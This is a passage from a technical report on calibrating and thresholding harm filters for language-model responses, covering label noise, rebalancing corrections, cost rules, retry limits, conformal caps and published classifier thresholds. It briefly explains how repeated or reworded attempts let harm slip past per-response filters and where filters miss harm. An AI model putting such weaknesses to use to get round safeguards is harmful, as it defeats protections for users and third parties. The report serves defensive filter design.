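Moslem, Kacmajor and colleagues (2026), in *Cluster, Route, Escalate*, rebuilt both versions of the router for telecommunications mathematics problems. They trained one on labels from single answers and the other on probabilities estimated from several answers, using the same 299 problems. On 201 test problems, the router trained on probabilities was more accurate at all three budgets.

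| Budget | Accuracy with one-answer labels | Accuracy with many-answer labels | Gain expected from greater use of the large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ms per token | 55.5% | 56.8% | 1.2 points |
| 25 ms per token | 62.1% | 63.4% | 0.8 points |
| 25 s per request | 56.4% | 60.4% | 2.1 points |

The last column matters because the second router also sent more problems to the large model. At the first budget, it sent 54.2% of problems to that model, compared with 50.7% for the first router. The large model answered 67.3% of all the problems correctly and the small one 34.0%, so sending an extra 3.5% of problems to the large model at random would raise accuracy by about 1.2 points (author's calculation). Almost all of the gain at that budget could therefore come from using the large model more often, but about half of the 4-point gain at the third budget remains after the same adjustment.

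That remainder could easily be due to chance. Moslem and colleagues give no interval for the difference between the two kinds of label, but when they compare the same router with other systems on these problems, the 95% intervals extend about 4 to 5 points on each side.

The experiment also did not compare ways of spending a fixed labelling budget, which is the choice a builder faces. Both routers trained on the same problems, so the second had more responses to learn from. A fair test would give one router single responses to several times as many problems. For a harm filter, the test should also use rare outcomes and measure calibration near the harm limit. Until someone runs such a test, the case for single responses to many prompts rests mainly on the variance formula.

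### Correcting for oversampling

When harmful responses are rare, builders often increase their share of the training data. Mishra and colleagues found that plain fine-tuning did not work well when only about 3.7% of their prompt-response pairs were harmful. They tried six approaches, including oversampling (repeating harmful examples) and undersampling (removing harmless ones), both of which raised the harmful share to 20%. Two of the five classifiers did best with oversampling, one with a weighted loss, one with focal loss and one with ordinary training.

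Oversampling harmful examples changes the meaning of the filter's score. Increasing their share of the training data from 3.7% to 20% is equivalent to counting each one about 6.5 times. A group of prompts with p = 0.133 then has equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses in the training data, so the filter scores it 0.5 (author's calculation).

The correction uses odds, which are a probability divided by one minus that probability. Let π be the original harmful share and π′ the share after rebalancing. The weight on each harmful example is

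w = [ π′/(1 − π′) ] / [ π/(1 − π) ]

and a rebalanced score s′ becomes

s = s′ / ( s′ + w·(1 − s′) )

With w = 6.5, a score of 0.5 becomes 0.13. The builder can instead leave the scores alone and raise the cutoff, so that a harm limit of 0.02 becomes a cutoff of about 0.117 (author's calculations). The same formula works for undersampling and for a loss that gives harmful examples a weight of w.

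The table shows the uncorrected scores that a perfectly trained filter would give in the running example, where 1.7% of single-draw labels are harmful (author's calculations).

| Group | Harm probability p | Score after rebalancing to 20% | Score after rebalancing to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 0.1% | 1.4% | 5.5% |
| Middle-risk | 5% | 43% | 75% |
| High-risk | 60% | 96% | 99% |

If the training set has equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, keeping the cutoff at 0.02 would block all 10,000 prompts. A cutoff of 0.5 would happen to give the right decisions, because it blocks every prompt whose p is above the original data's average harm rate of 1.7%. In another dataset, that average could be far from the harm limit. If harmful examples made up 20% of the training set, a cutoff of 0.5 would allow the middle-risk prompts.

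This correction applies only to rebalancing by label. If a builder adds more chemistry prompts and then draws responses to them normally, the chance of harm for each prompt stays the same and the scores need no correction. Applying the formula anyway would make the scores too low. The mix of prompts affects the scores only when the filter can't distinguish prompts with different harm probabilities.

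If the judge makes mistakes, the builder should first undo the rebalancing. This gives an estimate of the observed rate q, so the builder should compare it with the adjusted limit, which was 2.8% in the example with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate.

Focal loss keeps the ranking correct, but its scores are not probabilities, so they need their own correction. It reduces the penalty for examples that the filter already predicts well by multiplying the log loss by (1 − s)^γ for harmful examples and by s^γ for harmless ones. With γ = 2, a common choice, the expected loss is smallest at a score of about 0.07 for low-risk prompts and 0.25 for middle-risk ones, and a harm limit of 0.02 corresponds to a score of about 0.19 (author's calculations).

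Ding and colleagues had a similar imbalance when the small model rarely matched the large one, so they relaxed the label to require only that the small model come within a chosen margin. Moslem and colleagues point out that this has no effect when every answer is either right or wrong. The same applies to a yes-or-no harm verdict. A builder with severity scores could relax the definition of harm, but the filter would then estimate the probability of a milder kind of harm.

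Rebalancing adds no new information, and repeated harmful examples may be easier to memorize. Undersampling also discards data. To reach a 20% harmful share in the running example, the builder would have to delete about 9,150 of the 9,831 harmless labels (author's calculation). Ordinary log loss with large batches is worth trying first. If rebalancing still helps, the builder should check the corrected scores on data with the original harmful share, because the correction formula is exact only for a well-trained filter.

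### Why deleting suspicious labels is risky

Some methods for noisy labels would discard the "harmful" labels of middle-risk prompts as mistakes. How much damage this does depends on the method.

Small-loss selection keeps the examples with the lowest loss and drops the rest, usually a share equal to the estimated rate of wrong labels. Co-Teaching, which failed in some of Islam and colleagues' tests, works this way. Confident learning uses predictions from a model that did not train on the example. For each class, it averages the predicted probability of that class over the examples labelled with it. It treats an example's label as an error if the predicted probability of the other class is at least as high as that other class's average.

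The next table applies these ideas to the 10,000 single-draw labels, starting from perfectly accurate scores. The last three columns show what a filter would learn from the remaining labels (author's calculations).

| Rule | Labels deleted | Low-risk | Middle-risk | High-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every label | 0 | 0.1% | 5% | 60% |
| Delete labels that contradict the likelier outcome | 129 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
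| Confident learning | 89 | 0% | 5% | 100% |
| Small-loss selection, dropping 8.5% | 849 | 0% | 0% | No examples left |

The second rule deletes all 40 harmful labels from middle-risk prompts, so the filter would allow those prompts with complete confidence. Small-loss selection gives the same result if it drops only the 129 labels with the highest loss. If the builder instead sets it to drop 8.5% of labels, the share that disagrees with the wanted decision at a limit of 0.02, it deletes every harmful label in the dataset.

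Confident learning does better here because its thresholds adapt to the rarity of harm. It rejects a harmful label only when the predicted probability of a harmless response is at least 99%. For middle-risk prompts that probability is 95%, so it keeps their harmful labels. The method is safe only if the filter's scores are already good. A filter that could not yet separate middle-risk from low-risk prompts would give both a probability of harm of about 0.5%, and confident learning would then delete all 49 of their harmful labels (author's calculation).

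A surprising label can still be a mistake by the judge. In the running example with an imperfect judge, about 92% of the flags on low-risk prompts are wrong, compared with 17% on middle-risk prompts (author's calculation). The builder should therefore have someone reread the response and change the label only if the verdict was wrong. If the response is harmful, it should stay in the data, even if the prompt rarely produces harm.

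That example has only about 250 flags, so a reviewer can check all of them. Checking only the most surprising ones would make the judge's error rates differ from prompt to prompt, and the simple correction for r and f would no longer apply. If the reviewer removes every false flag, f falls to zero while recall stays at 90%. The observed rate is then 0.9p, and a harm limit of 2% corresponds to a cutoff of 1.8% (author's calculation).

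## Setting the blocking threshold

A trained filter gives each prompt a score that estimates its harm probability, p. The operator blocks prompts that score above a harm limit, τ. The running example uses a limit of 0.02, but an operator could choose 0.2 or 0.0002. The operator can set the limit by comparing how bad it is to let harm through with how bad it is to block something harmless, or by capping the rate of one of these mistakes and using whatever cutoff meets the cap.

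### The cost rule

Suppose a harmful response costs c_harm, and blocking a response that would have been harmless costs c_block. If the filter allows a prompt, the expected cost is p·c_harm. If it blocks the prompt, the expected cost is (1 − p)·c_block. Blocking is therefore cheaper when p is above

c_block / (c_block + c_harm)

This rule comes from Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). Multiplying both costs by the same number changes no decision, so the operator only has to choose their ratio. A limit of 2% corresponds to the ratio used earlier to weight training errors, which counts one harmful response as much as 49 wrongful blocks. The table applies that ratio to the running example, with the cost of a wrongful block set to 1 (author's calculations).

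| Filter | Harmful responses let through | Harmless responses blocked | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks nothing | 169 | 0 | 8,281 |
| Blocks high-risk prompts | 49 | 80 | 2,481 |
| Blocks high-risk and middle-risk prompts | 9 | 840 | 1,281 |
| Blocks everything | 0 | 9,831 | 9,831 |

The losses from wrong decisions can be non-financial, and they can differ from case to case. In an example from Elkan, a bank decides whether to approve card payments. It gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment, loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one, earns 2% on a legitimate payment it approves, and loses the whole amount on a fraudulent one it approves. The bank should refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above 15.5%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above 3.8% (author's calculations).

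In a harm filter, the severity of the harm takes the place of the size of the payment (author's calculations).

| One harmful response counts as | Harm limit | Groups the filter should block |
|---|---|---|
| 4 wrongful blocks | 20% | High-risk |
| 49 wrongful blocks | 2% | High-risk and middle-risk |
| 1,999 wrongful blocks | 0.05% | All three |

If a prompt can lead to several kinds of harm, the expected losses from each kind need to be added together, because the prompt can stay below each separate limit and still be worth blocking. Suppose mild harm counts as 49 wrongful blocks and severe harm as 4,999, which gives limits of 2% and 0.02%. A prompt with a 1.5% chance of mild harm and a 0.015% chance of severe harm is below both limits, but its expected loss, measured in wrongful blocks, is about 1.48 if the filter allows it and 0.98 if the filter blocks it (author's calculation).

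The operator also has to decide how bad a block is when the response would have been harmful, which the rule above sets at zero. If a block is equally bad either way, the limit becomes c_block/c_harm, so a limit of 2% means that one harmful response is as bad as 50 blocks instead of 49. The limit changes more when c_block and c_harm are closer. If a harmful response is four times as bad as a block, the limit is 25% instead of 20% (author's calculations). Elkan found an inconsistency of this kind in a well-known German credit dataset, which assigns the bank a cost for refusing a good customer but not for refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases.

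No dataset can determine how much weight to give each kind of error. An operator who blocks too much loses users, but much of the damage from a harmful response falls on other people, so an operator who counts only its own losses will set the threshold too high and block too little. It may help to ask reviewers a concrete question about the ratio, such as whether they would refuse 49 ordinary chemistry questions to stop one harmful response of a given kind.

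Elkan recommends training on the data as they are, then choosing the cutoff according to how bad each kind of error is. That works directly if the scores are calibrated. If they rank prompts well but are too extreme, the operator can set the cutoff at the score where about 2% of responses turn out to be harmful. If the labels come from an imperfect judge, the operator should also convert the limit to the corresponding rate of harmful labels, which was 2.8% in the earlier example.

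### Repeated attempts

The cost rule assumes one response per prompt, but a user can often send the same prompt again. If one harmful response does all the damage, as with working instructions for a weapon, the operator should compare τ with the chance of at least one harmful response in N attempts. Setting 1 − (1 − p)^N equal to τ and solving for p gives the limit for a single response:

1 − (1 − τ)^(1/N)

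The table shows how quickly this limit falls for τ = 0.02 (author's calculations).

| Attempts, N | Limit for one response | Chance of harm, low-risk prompt | Chance of harm, middle-risk prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.1% | 5% |
| 10 | 0.20% | 1.0% | 40% |
| 20 | 0.10% | 1.98% | 64% |
| 100 | 0.020% | 9.5% | 99.4% |

At 21 or more attempts, the filter would have to block every prompt, including the low-risk ones. A more accurate prompt filter can't solve this, because the low-risk prompts actually do produce a harmful response about once in 1,000 tries.

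The operator can instead cap retries. A cap of 20 attempts would keep the low-risk prompts just within the limit. The cap should cover reworded versions of a request as well as exact copies, because a small change in wording can raise p by several orders of magnitude.

Adding a response filter that stops a share c of harmful responses lowers the chance that one attempt delivers harm from p to (1 − c)·p. At 100 attempts, a filter that stops 80% of harmful responses is enough for the operator to allow low-risk prompts (author's calculation). This assumes that the filter misses harmful responses at random. If it always misses the same kind, a user who keeps trying will eventually get one.

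The stricter limit is not always necessary. If each harmful response does separate damage, as an insult might, then N attempts multiply both the expected harm and the number of harmless responses that blocking would prevent, so the limit stays at 2%. Most users also don't retry. If 5% of the people who send a low-risk prompt try 100 times and the rest try once, the average chance of harm per person is about 0.6%, which is below the limit (author's calculation). But people who retry are probably more likely to want the harmful response, so an average over all users may understate the damage.

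### When the harm probability is uncertain

The operator never knows p exactly, but for a single attempt the rule uses only the mean of the estimate, because that mean is the chance of harm however wide the estimate is. The earlier prompt with no harmful responses in 10 draws has an estimate of Beta(0.4, 14), with a mean of 2.8%. The cost rule blocks this prompt even though its p is probably below 2%, because the harm prevented if p is higher outweighs the wrongful blocks if p is lower.

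With several attempts, the spread of the estimate matters too. Putting the mean into 1 − (1 − p)^N gives a 25% chance of harm in 10 attempts. Averaging over all the values p might have, using the Beta formula from Feng and colleagues, gives the correct figure of about 20%. For 100 attempts, the two figures are 94% and 57% (author's calculations). Using the mean overstates the risk because further attempts add little when p is high, since harm usually occurs within the first few, and may never produce harm when p is very low.

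Using only the mean instead of the full distribution can change the decision. With no harmful response in 10 draws and the Beta distribution fitted to the running example, the mean gives a 2.3% chance of harm in 10 attempts, which is above the limit, while the full distribution gives 1.7%, which is below it. But an estimate that uses the three true groups gives 3.0% (author's calculations), so assuming a smooth Beta curve causes a larger error here than using only the mean. Either error is large enough to put the prompt on the wrong side of the limit. Drawing more responses is safer than refining the formula.

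Rankings can also change with the number of attempts. Feng and colleagues compared automated attacks on GPT-4.1-mini and found that one succeeded less often than another on a single attempt but more often within 15 attempts. Similarly, an operator who compares two filters by the harm they let through on a single attempt could choose the one that lets through more harm when users retry.

### Capping wrongful blocks

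Many operators would rather not put a number on how bad harm is. Under the Neyman–Pearson rule, they instead cap the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless prompts that the filter blocks, and choose the cutoff that catches the most harm within that cap.

If the cutoff is chosen so that the filter only just meets a cap on a sample, say blocking 5% of the harmless prompts, it is about as likely to exceed that cap on new data as to stay below it. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tested this method on 1,000 simulated datasets, and the true false positive rate exceeded 5% in about half of them. Cross-validation did no better.

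Their solution leaves a margin. The builder sets aside n harmless prompts that played no part in training, scores them, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. If the cutoff is the k-th score, the chance that the true false-positive rate exceeds the cap α is at most

Σ C(n, j) · (1 − α)^j · α^(n − j), summed over j from k to n

The builder picks the smallest k for which this sum is no more than an accepted chance of error, δ. The strictest possible choice is k = n, where the sum is (1 − α)^n, so the method needs at least

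ln δ / ln(1 − α)

harmless prompts. For a 1% cap at 95% confidence this is 299, and for a 0.1% cap it is 2,995. With exactly 299 prompts, the filter can block only prompts that score above every one of them. A larger sample needs less margin. With 1,000 harmless prompts the filter may block 4 of them (0.4%), and with 10,000 it may block 83 (0.83%) (author's calculations).

### What counts as a harmless prompt

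The Neyman–Pearson rule assumes that every prompt is either harmful or harmless. When the same prompt can produce both harmful and harmless responses, the builder must define "harmless", and the definition can determine which prompts the filter blocks. The table shows the false-positive rates of two filters in the running example under three definitions (author's calculations).

| A prompt is harmless if | Harmless prompts | Filter blocks high-risk only | Filter blocks high-risk and middle-risk |
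|---|---|---|---|
| Its harm probability is at most 2% | 9,000 | 0% | 0% |
| It usually gives a harmless response | 9,800 | 0% | 8.2% |
| Its one sampled response was harmless | 9,831 | 0.8% | 8.5% |

With a 1% cap, only the definition based on the harm limit permits the filter that the operator wants. Single-draw labels would lead the operator to allow nearly all the middle-risk prompts, because 760 of the 800 are labeled harmless in the calibration set. The single-draw rate is still meaningful because it measures the share of harmless responses that users lose, but the operator would have to cap it at about 9% to get the same filter.

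An operator who adopts a 1% cap with single-draw labels also implicitly judges how bad a harmful response is compared with a wrongful block. The cap implies a ratio between 0.67 and 19, the range in which blocking only the high-risk prompts is the best policy (author's calculation).

The definition based on the harm limit requires drawing many responses to each calibration prompt. If a prompt counts as harmless after 149 harmless responses in a row, the builder needs to test about 386 random prompts from the running example to find 299 that pass. At Broadwater's price per response, this costs about $5 (author's calculation). The prompts that pass will be slightly safer than harmless prompts in general, so in use the filter may block slightly more than the cap allows.

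A builder could also define harmless prompts by intent. This avoids sampling answers to each prompt repeatedly, but the cap then protects people who ask innocent questions, including those that sometimes get harmful answers.

### Calibrating on noisy labels

Theory supports the finding that noisy labels make the cap too strict. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (Yao, Rava and colleagues, 2021) shows that a Neyman–Pearson classifier that ignores label noise still meets its cap, but by far too wide a margin. In one of the paper's examples, 15% of the cases recorded in each class belong to the other class, and the cap is 5%. If the protected class is "harmless", the resulting cutoff blocks only 0.6% of truly harmless cases and catches 30% of harmful ones. With clean labels, the cutoff would block 5% and catch 64% (calculated for this report from the paper's distributions).

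As in the running example, the cause is that harmful cases among the supposedly harmless ones have high scores and push the cutoff up. Yao and colleagues correct for this with a lower bound on the amount of noise. An ordinary estimate is not enough, because even with estimates that were right on average, the corrected classifier exceeded the cap more often than intended.

Noisy labels alone aren't enough to determine the amount of noise. In *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood*, Zhang, Tian and Li (2026) assume a particular mathematical relationship between the classes, which makes the noise rates recoverable.

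Both corrections also assume that noise depends only on the true class, which is not true of single-draw labels. The direction of the error should be the same, but the size of the correction may be wrong. Drawing more responses to the calibration prompts is simpler, since the builder controls this kind of noise.

### Capping missed harm

An operator who worries more about harm than about wrongful blocks can instead cap the share of harm that the filter misses. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, do this for filters made by instructing a general-purpose language model to answer "block" or "allow". Such a filter often has no score to threshold, because some interfaces, such as the one to Anthropic's Claude models, do not provide token probabilities. The builder can still make the filter stricter or more lenient by changing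 its instructions.

One method writes a pool of candidate instructions and tests each one on attacks that weren't used to write them. It calculates an upper confidence bound on each candidate's miss rate and discards candidates whose bound is above the cap. It then picks the remaining candidate that lets the most benign prompts through, or none if all were discarded.

Testing more candidates requires more data, because one of them may do well by luck. To certify a miss rate below 5% at 95% confidence, a single candidate must catch at least 59 attacks without missing any. With 20 candidates, each must catch at least 117 (author's calculations). On four datasets covering attempts to override a model's instructions or extract private information, the chosen filters consistently stayed within the cap and let more benign prompts through when it was looser.

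A cap on misses can force an operator to block many ordinary prompts when the last few harmful responses come from them. In the running example, the filter that blocks both riskier groups misses 9 of 169 harmful responses, or 5.3%. To meet a 5% cap, the operator would also have to block about 550 low-risk prompts, which would prevent about half a harmful response on average (author's calculation).

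### Capping the harm that gets through

An operator may care less about the share of harm missed than about how often harm reaches users. Conformal risk control caps that rate directly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, start from a loss for each case. For a harm filter, the loss is 1 if the filter allows the prompt and the response is harmful, and 0 otherwise. With n calibration cases, the builder picks the most lenient cutoff for which

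(total loss + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The expected loss on the next case is then at most α. The extra 1 in the numerator treats the next case as if it were harmful and got through, so even with no losses, n must be at least 1/α − 1, which is 999 cases for a cap of 0.1%.

If the builder calibrates on all 10,000 prompts in the running example, a 0.1% cap permits at most 9 harmful responses from allowed prompts. The filter that blocks both riskier groups lets through 9 on average, but in about 41% of calibration sets it would let through more, and the builder would need a stricter cutoff. A 0.2% cap permits 19, which this filter would exceed in only about 1 in 1,000 sets. A 1% cap permits 99, so the builder could allow every middle-risk prompt (author's calculations). Only 1.7% of responses are harmful without any filter, so a cap that sounds strict may do little.

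*CORA* (2026) uses this method for AI agents that operate phone apps, with a 1% cap as an example. It describes the result as a limit on the share of autonomous actions that are harmful, but the formula divides by all proposed actions, including those the filter blocks. With a 1% cap, if the filter allows only half of the proposed actions, up to 2% of the actions the agent carries out could be harmful (author's calculation).

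The guarantee also holds only on average over calibration sets, whereas the Neyman–Pearson method above controls the chance of exceeding the cap. In a test on medical images with a cap of 10%, Angelopoulos and colleagues measured an average loss of 9.87% over 1,000 random splits, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. Roughly 45% of the splits therefore probably exceeded the cap (author's calculation, assuming a normal distribution). Chance variation in the test images contributes to that figure, but an operator who needs confidence in one particular filter should still leave more margin.

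The guarantee requires that the loss never rise as the cutoff gets stricter and that future prompts resemble the calibration prompts. A loss that measures harm let through meets the first condition. The second can fail if attackers change their methods. The guarantee also covers all traffic together, so harm in one category could be far above the cap. If users can retry, the builder can draw N responses to each calibration prompt and set the loss to 1 if any response is harmful.

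Conformal risk control works well with single-draw labels. Its cap applies to the next response, which is itself a single draw, so a label from a perfect judge contains no noise. For a builder who wants to use single-draw labels and one simple cap, this method is therefore a better choice than a cap on false positives.

The imperfect judge from the earlier example flags about 98 responses to low-risk prompts, nearly all of them wrongly. With a 0.1% cap, the builder would conclude that even the low-risk prompts are too dangerous and block everything. It is simpler to have people check all the flagged responses than to subtract the expected number of false flags. Subtracting would correct the average, but it would also give unflagged responses a negative loss that rises to zero when the filter blocks them, which breaks the condition on the cutoff. Checking the flagged responses doesn't catch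 the 10% of harmful responses that the judge misses, so the builder should also lower the cap from 0.1% to 0.09% (author's calculations).

Research on noisy labels in conformal methods mostly concerns the related task of producing a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a stated probability. In *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022) calibrated an image classifier on labels from one annotator and tested it against the majority view of about 50. They aimed for sets that contained the majority label 90% of the time and got about 93%. Noise usually makes the answers look less predictable, so the method produces larger sets than necessary.

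In one important exception, changing labels of the rarest class to the most common one made the sets contain the right answer less often than intended. A judge who misses harm makes the same kind of mistake, since harmful responses are rare and a missed one gets the common label. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) shows more generally that noise can raise or lower this rate, depending on the classifier's scores. A builder therefore can't assume that errors caused by noisy labels will be in the safe direction.

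### Thresholds that developers use

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Anthropic, 2025) describes one classifier for prompts and one for responses. The researchers tried many combinations of thresholds and chose the one that caught the most attacks while keeping false positives within three limits. On WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, the false-positive rate could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points for longer conversations and could be at most 5% for single questions. On OR-Bench, a test of needless refusals, it could rise by at most 5 percentage points.

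This is the simple form of the Neyman–Pearson rule, with a cap on the observed rate and no margin for chance. The system blocked 95% of new attempts to get around the safeguards, compared with 14% for the unprotected model. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. This is only about 19 conversations, so the true increase could plausibly be between 0.2 and 0.6 points (author's calculation).

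Without such a cap, an earlier prototype that the researchers had designed primarily for robustness refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) used a stricter target for a later system. They set thresholds so that the filter refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations. Setting thresholds this way requires no harm labels, because nearly all ordinary conversations are harmless. The table compares the versions for which both papers describe the threshold.

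| System | How the researchers set the threshold | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | Robustness first | About 44% |
| Improved 2025 system | Highest recall under three caps | 0.38 points more than without it |
| Prompt and response classifiers, 2026 paper | 0.1% on WildChat | 0.073% |
| Single classifier for the whole exchange | 0.1% on WildChat | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 0.1% on WildChat for the second stage | 0.036% |

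The last three systems had the same target but refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of real traffic. A threshold set on public conversations therefore only roughly predicts the refusal rate in use. These rates also can't be compared directly with the running example, where the wanted filter blocks 10% of prompts, because the invented set contains many more risky prompts than ordinary traffic does.

A low overall false-positive rate can hide a high rate for some users. In the 2025 study, false positives rose more noticeably for questions about chemistry. If chemistry made up 1% of traffic and accounted for all the extra refusals, an overall increase of 0.38 points would mean refusing 38% of chemistry questions (author's calculation). An operator can guard against this by capping the false-positive rate separately for each sensitive subject.

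The final system of Cunningham and colleagues refused 0.05% of traffic. It has two stages, whose thresholds differ because of the cost rule. The first stage monitors every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that uses more compute. A false alarm at this stage wastes only some computing time, so the threshold can be low. A false alarm at the second stage denies the user an answer, so the threshold there is higher, and the system refuses fewer than 1 in 100 of the exchanges that reach it (author's calculation). According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also uses two stages, the first of which checks whether the topic is a high-risk one such as biology.

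Other developers release filters that operators run themselves. Jawad and colleagues list Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma among the filters with a fixed policy, and write that no existing design has a procedure for choosing the policy under an explicit risk level. An operator who installs such a filter has to work out its error rates on local traffic. If the filter has selectable modes, such as Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes, the operator can measure each mode's error rates and compare the total losses from those errors.

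Anthropic's more recent documents describe thresholds in terms of a "safety margin", a band of benign and low-risk requests that the classifiers block on purpose to be surer of catching similar dangerous ones. Anthropic made the margin larger for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models. For Fable 5.1, it chose a wider margin for cybersecurity because the model was more capable in that area. A more capable model can do more damage with one harmful response, so the cost rule also supports a wider margin. Better classifiers can reduce wrongful blocks even when the policy is cautious, and Fable 5.1's filter produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch.

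Blocks are also less disruptive in Fable 5. When a classifier flags a biology question, the system switches to a less capable model, which may still give a useful answer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update in August cut these switches by about 85%. If a switch is a quarter as bad for the user as a refusal, and a harmful response still counts as 49 refusals, the harm limit falls from 2% to about 0.5% (author's calculation). An operator with a safe fallback can therefore set a stricter limit than one that can only refuse.

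## Testing the filter, and when the prompt alone is not enough

Suppose a filter scores every prompt in the running example at its true harm probability, p. No prompt filter can do better, but it looks inaccurate when a tester compares its decisions with individual responses. With a cutoff of 0.02, it blocks all 1,000 middle-risk and high-risk prompts, and 84% of the responses to them would have been harmless. The table compares that cutoff with one that blocks only the high-risk group (author's calculations).

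| | Blocks high-risk only | Blocks high-risk and middle-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses stopped (recall) | 71% | 95% |
| Blocked responses that would have been harmful (precision) | 60% | 16% |
| Blocked responses that would have been harmless | 40% | 84% |
| F1 | 0.65 | 0.27 |

F1, a common summary of precision and recall, is twice their product divided by their sum. A tester who used F1 to choose the cutoff would allow every middle-risk prompt, because F1 doesn't reflect the operator's decision to count one harmful response as much as 49 wrongful blocks.

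Another common summary is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision as the cutoff falls and recall rises from 0 to 1. A filter that scores prompts at random has an area equal to the share of harmful responses, 0.017 in the running example. The filter with perfect scores gets only 0.46 to 0.49, depending on how the tester handles ties (author's calculation). Its area could reach 1 only if each prompt either always or never produced a harmful response.

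### Measures for chance outcomes

Recall weighted by harm counts each prompt in proportion to its harm probability:

(sum of p over blocked prompts) / (sum of p over all prompts)

The filter that blocks only high-risk prompts catches 20% of the prompts above the harm limit, but those prompts account for 71% of the harm. A tester can estimate the share of harm blocked without knowing p, by taking a single response to each prompt and calculating what fraction of the harmful ones the filter would have blocked. If some harms are worse than others, the tester can weight each harmful response by its severity.

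A calibration plot shows whether the filter's scores match the actual rates of harm. The tester sorts the test prompts by score, divides them into groups, and plots each group's average score against its share of harmful responses. For a calibrated filter, the points lie near the diagonal. Ten groups of equal width from 0 to 1 would be too coarse here, because the first would contain 9,800 of the 10,000 prompts. Near the harm limit, each group should cover a narrow range of scores but still contain many prompts, because even with 1,000 prompts and 20 harmful responses, the 95% interval for a group's harm rate runs from about 1.2% to 3.1% (author's calculation).

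A filter can be calibrated and still make bad decisions. The filter in an earlier example can't distinguish middle-risk from low-risk prompts and gives all 9,800 of them a score of 0.005. If it scores the high-risk prompts correctly, all its points lie on the diagonal, yet it allows every middle-risk prompt.

The Brier score can detect this fault. It is the average squared difference between the filter's score and the 0-or-1 outcome, the same squared loss used earlier for training. Lower is better, but the best possible value is the average of p(1 − p), not zero. The next table gives the expected Brier score and log loss for three filters (author's calculations).

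| Filter | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gives every prompt the average, 0.0169 | 0.0166 | 0.086 |
| Can't separate low-risk from middle-risk | 0.0097 | 0.044 |
| Scores equal to p | 0.0095 | 0.036 |

The second filter lets through all 40 harmful responses from the middle-risk group, but its Brier score is only 2% worse than the third filter's. Its log loss is about 22% worse, which is another reason to prefer log loss when the harm limit is low.

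A tester can still detect a small difference in Brier score by comparing both filters on the same responses. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the difference on each question and then the standard error of those differences. With 10,000 single responses, each filter's Brier score has a standard error of about 0.0007, which is too large to detect a difference of 0.0002. The standard error of the paired difference is only about 0.00006 (author's calculations).

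Most of these measures need just one response per test prompt, as long as there are many prompts.

| What the tester wants to know | Measure | Responses per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| How much harm the filter stops | Recall weighted by harm | One |
| How many blocks are unnecessary | Precision | One |
| Whether scores match harm rates in groups of prompts | Calibration plot | One |
| Which of two filters has scores closer to p | Brier score or log loss | One |
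| How far one filter's scores are from p on average | Brier score minus the average of p(1 − p) | At least two |
| Whether the filter was right to allow a given prompt | Comparison of p with the harm limit | Often 149 or more |

The fifth measure needs pairs of responses to estimate the average of p(1 − p), as in the pilot sample described earlier.

Live traffic alone can't provide these results, because the operator never sees how the model would have answered a blocked prompt. The tester has to run a sample of blocked prompts through the model offline, without showing users the responses.

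### Intervals that resample whole prompts

As with training data, ten responses to each of 1,000 prompts are less informative than one response to each of 10,000. Miller points out that a standard error calculated from the pooled answers is wrong, because answers to the same question are not independent.

Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, describes the adjustment for texts written by the same person. It works equally well for responses to the same prompt. Clustering multiplies the variance by about

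1 + ρ·(k − 1)

where k is the number of responses per prompt and ρ here is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between prompts (not the flip rate of earlier sections). In the running example ρ is 0.43, so ten responses per prompt multiply the variance of the harm rate by 4.9. The 10,000 responses are worth about 2,060 independent ones, and an interval that ignored the clustering would be less than half as wide as it should be (author's calculations).

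For a measure such as recall, it is easier to resample the data than to derive a formula. The tester

1. draws as many prompts as the test contains, at random and with replacement, keeping all the responses to each prompt together;
2. recalculates the measure on the new sample;
3. repeats this at least 1,000 times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The cluster bootstrap resamples whole prompts, keeping each prompt's responses together. For the filter that blocks only high-risk prompts, it would put the standard error of recall at about 5.9 percentage points with 1,000 prompts and ten responses each. Resampling individual responses would give about 3.5 points, which is correct only for 10,000 prompts with one response each (author's calculations).

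If the test set contains several wordings of one request, the tester should resample whole requests, because the wordings are not independent examples even if their harm probabilities differ widely. For the same reason, all the wordings of a request should go into the same set, either training or test.

The bootstrap becomes unreliable when few prompts produce harm. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) resampled 20 items with 84 responses each. For one effect on harmful responses, the ordinary test gave a p-value of 0.025 and the bootstrap gave 0.18, because some resamples contained almost no variation in harm. The paper kept 0.025 as its main result, but with only 20 items it is weak evidence.

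Anglin simulated small samples and compared the cluster bootstrap with a hierarchical version, which also resamples the texts within each person. With 20 people and about 30 texts per person, the cluster version's 95% intervals contained the true value 91.7% of the time, and the hierarchical version's did so 94.7% of the time. With about three texts per person, the hierarchical intervals were wider than necessary. Both versions included a correction that adds one imaginary person with one success and one failure.

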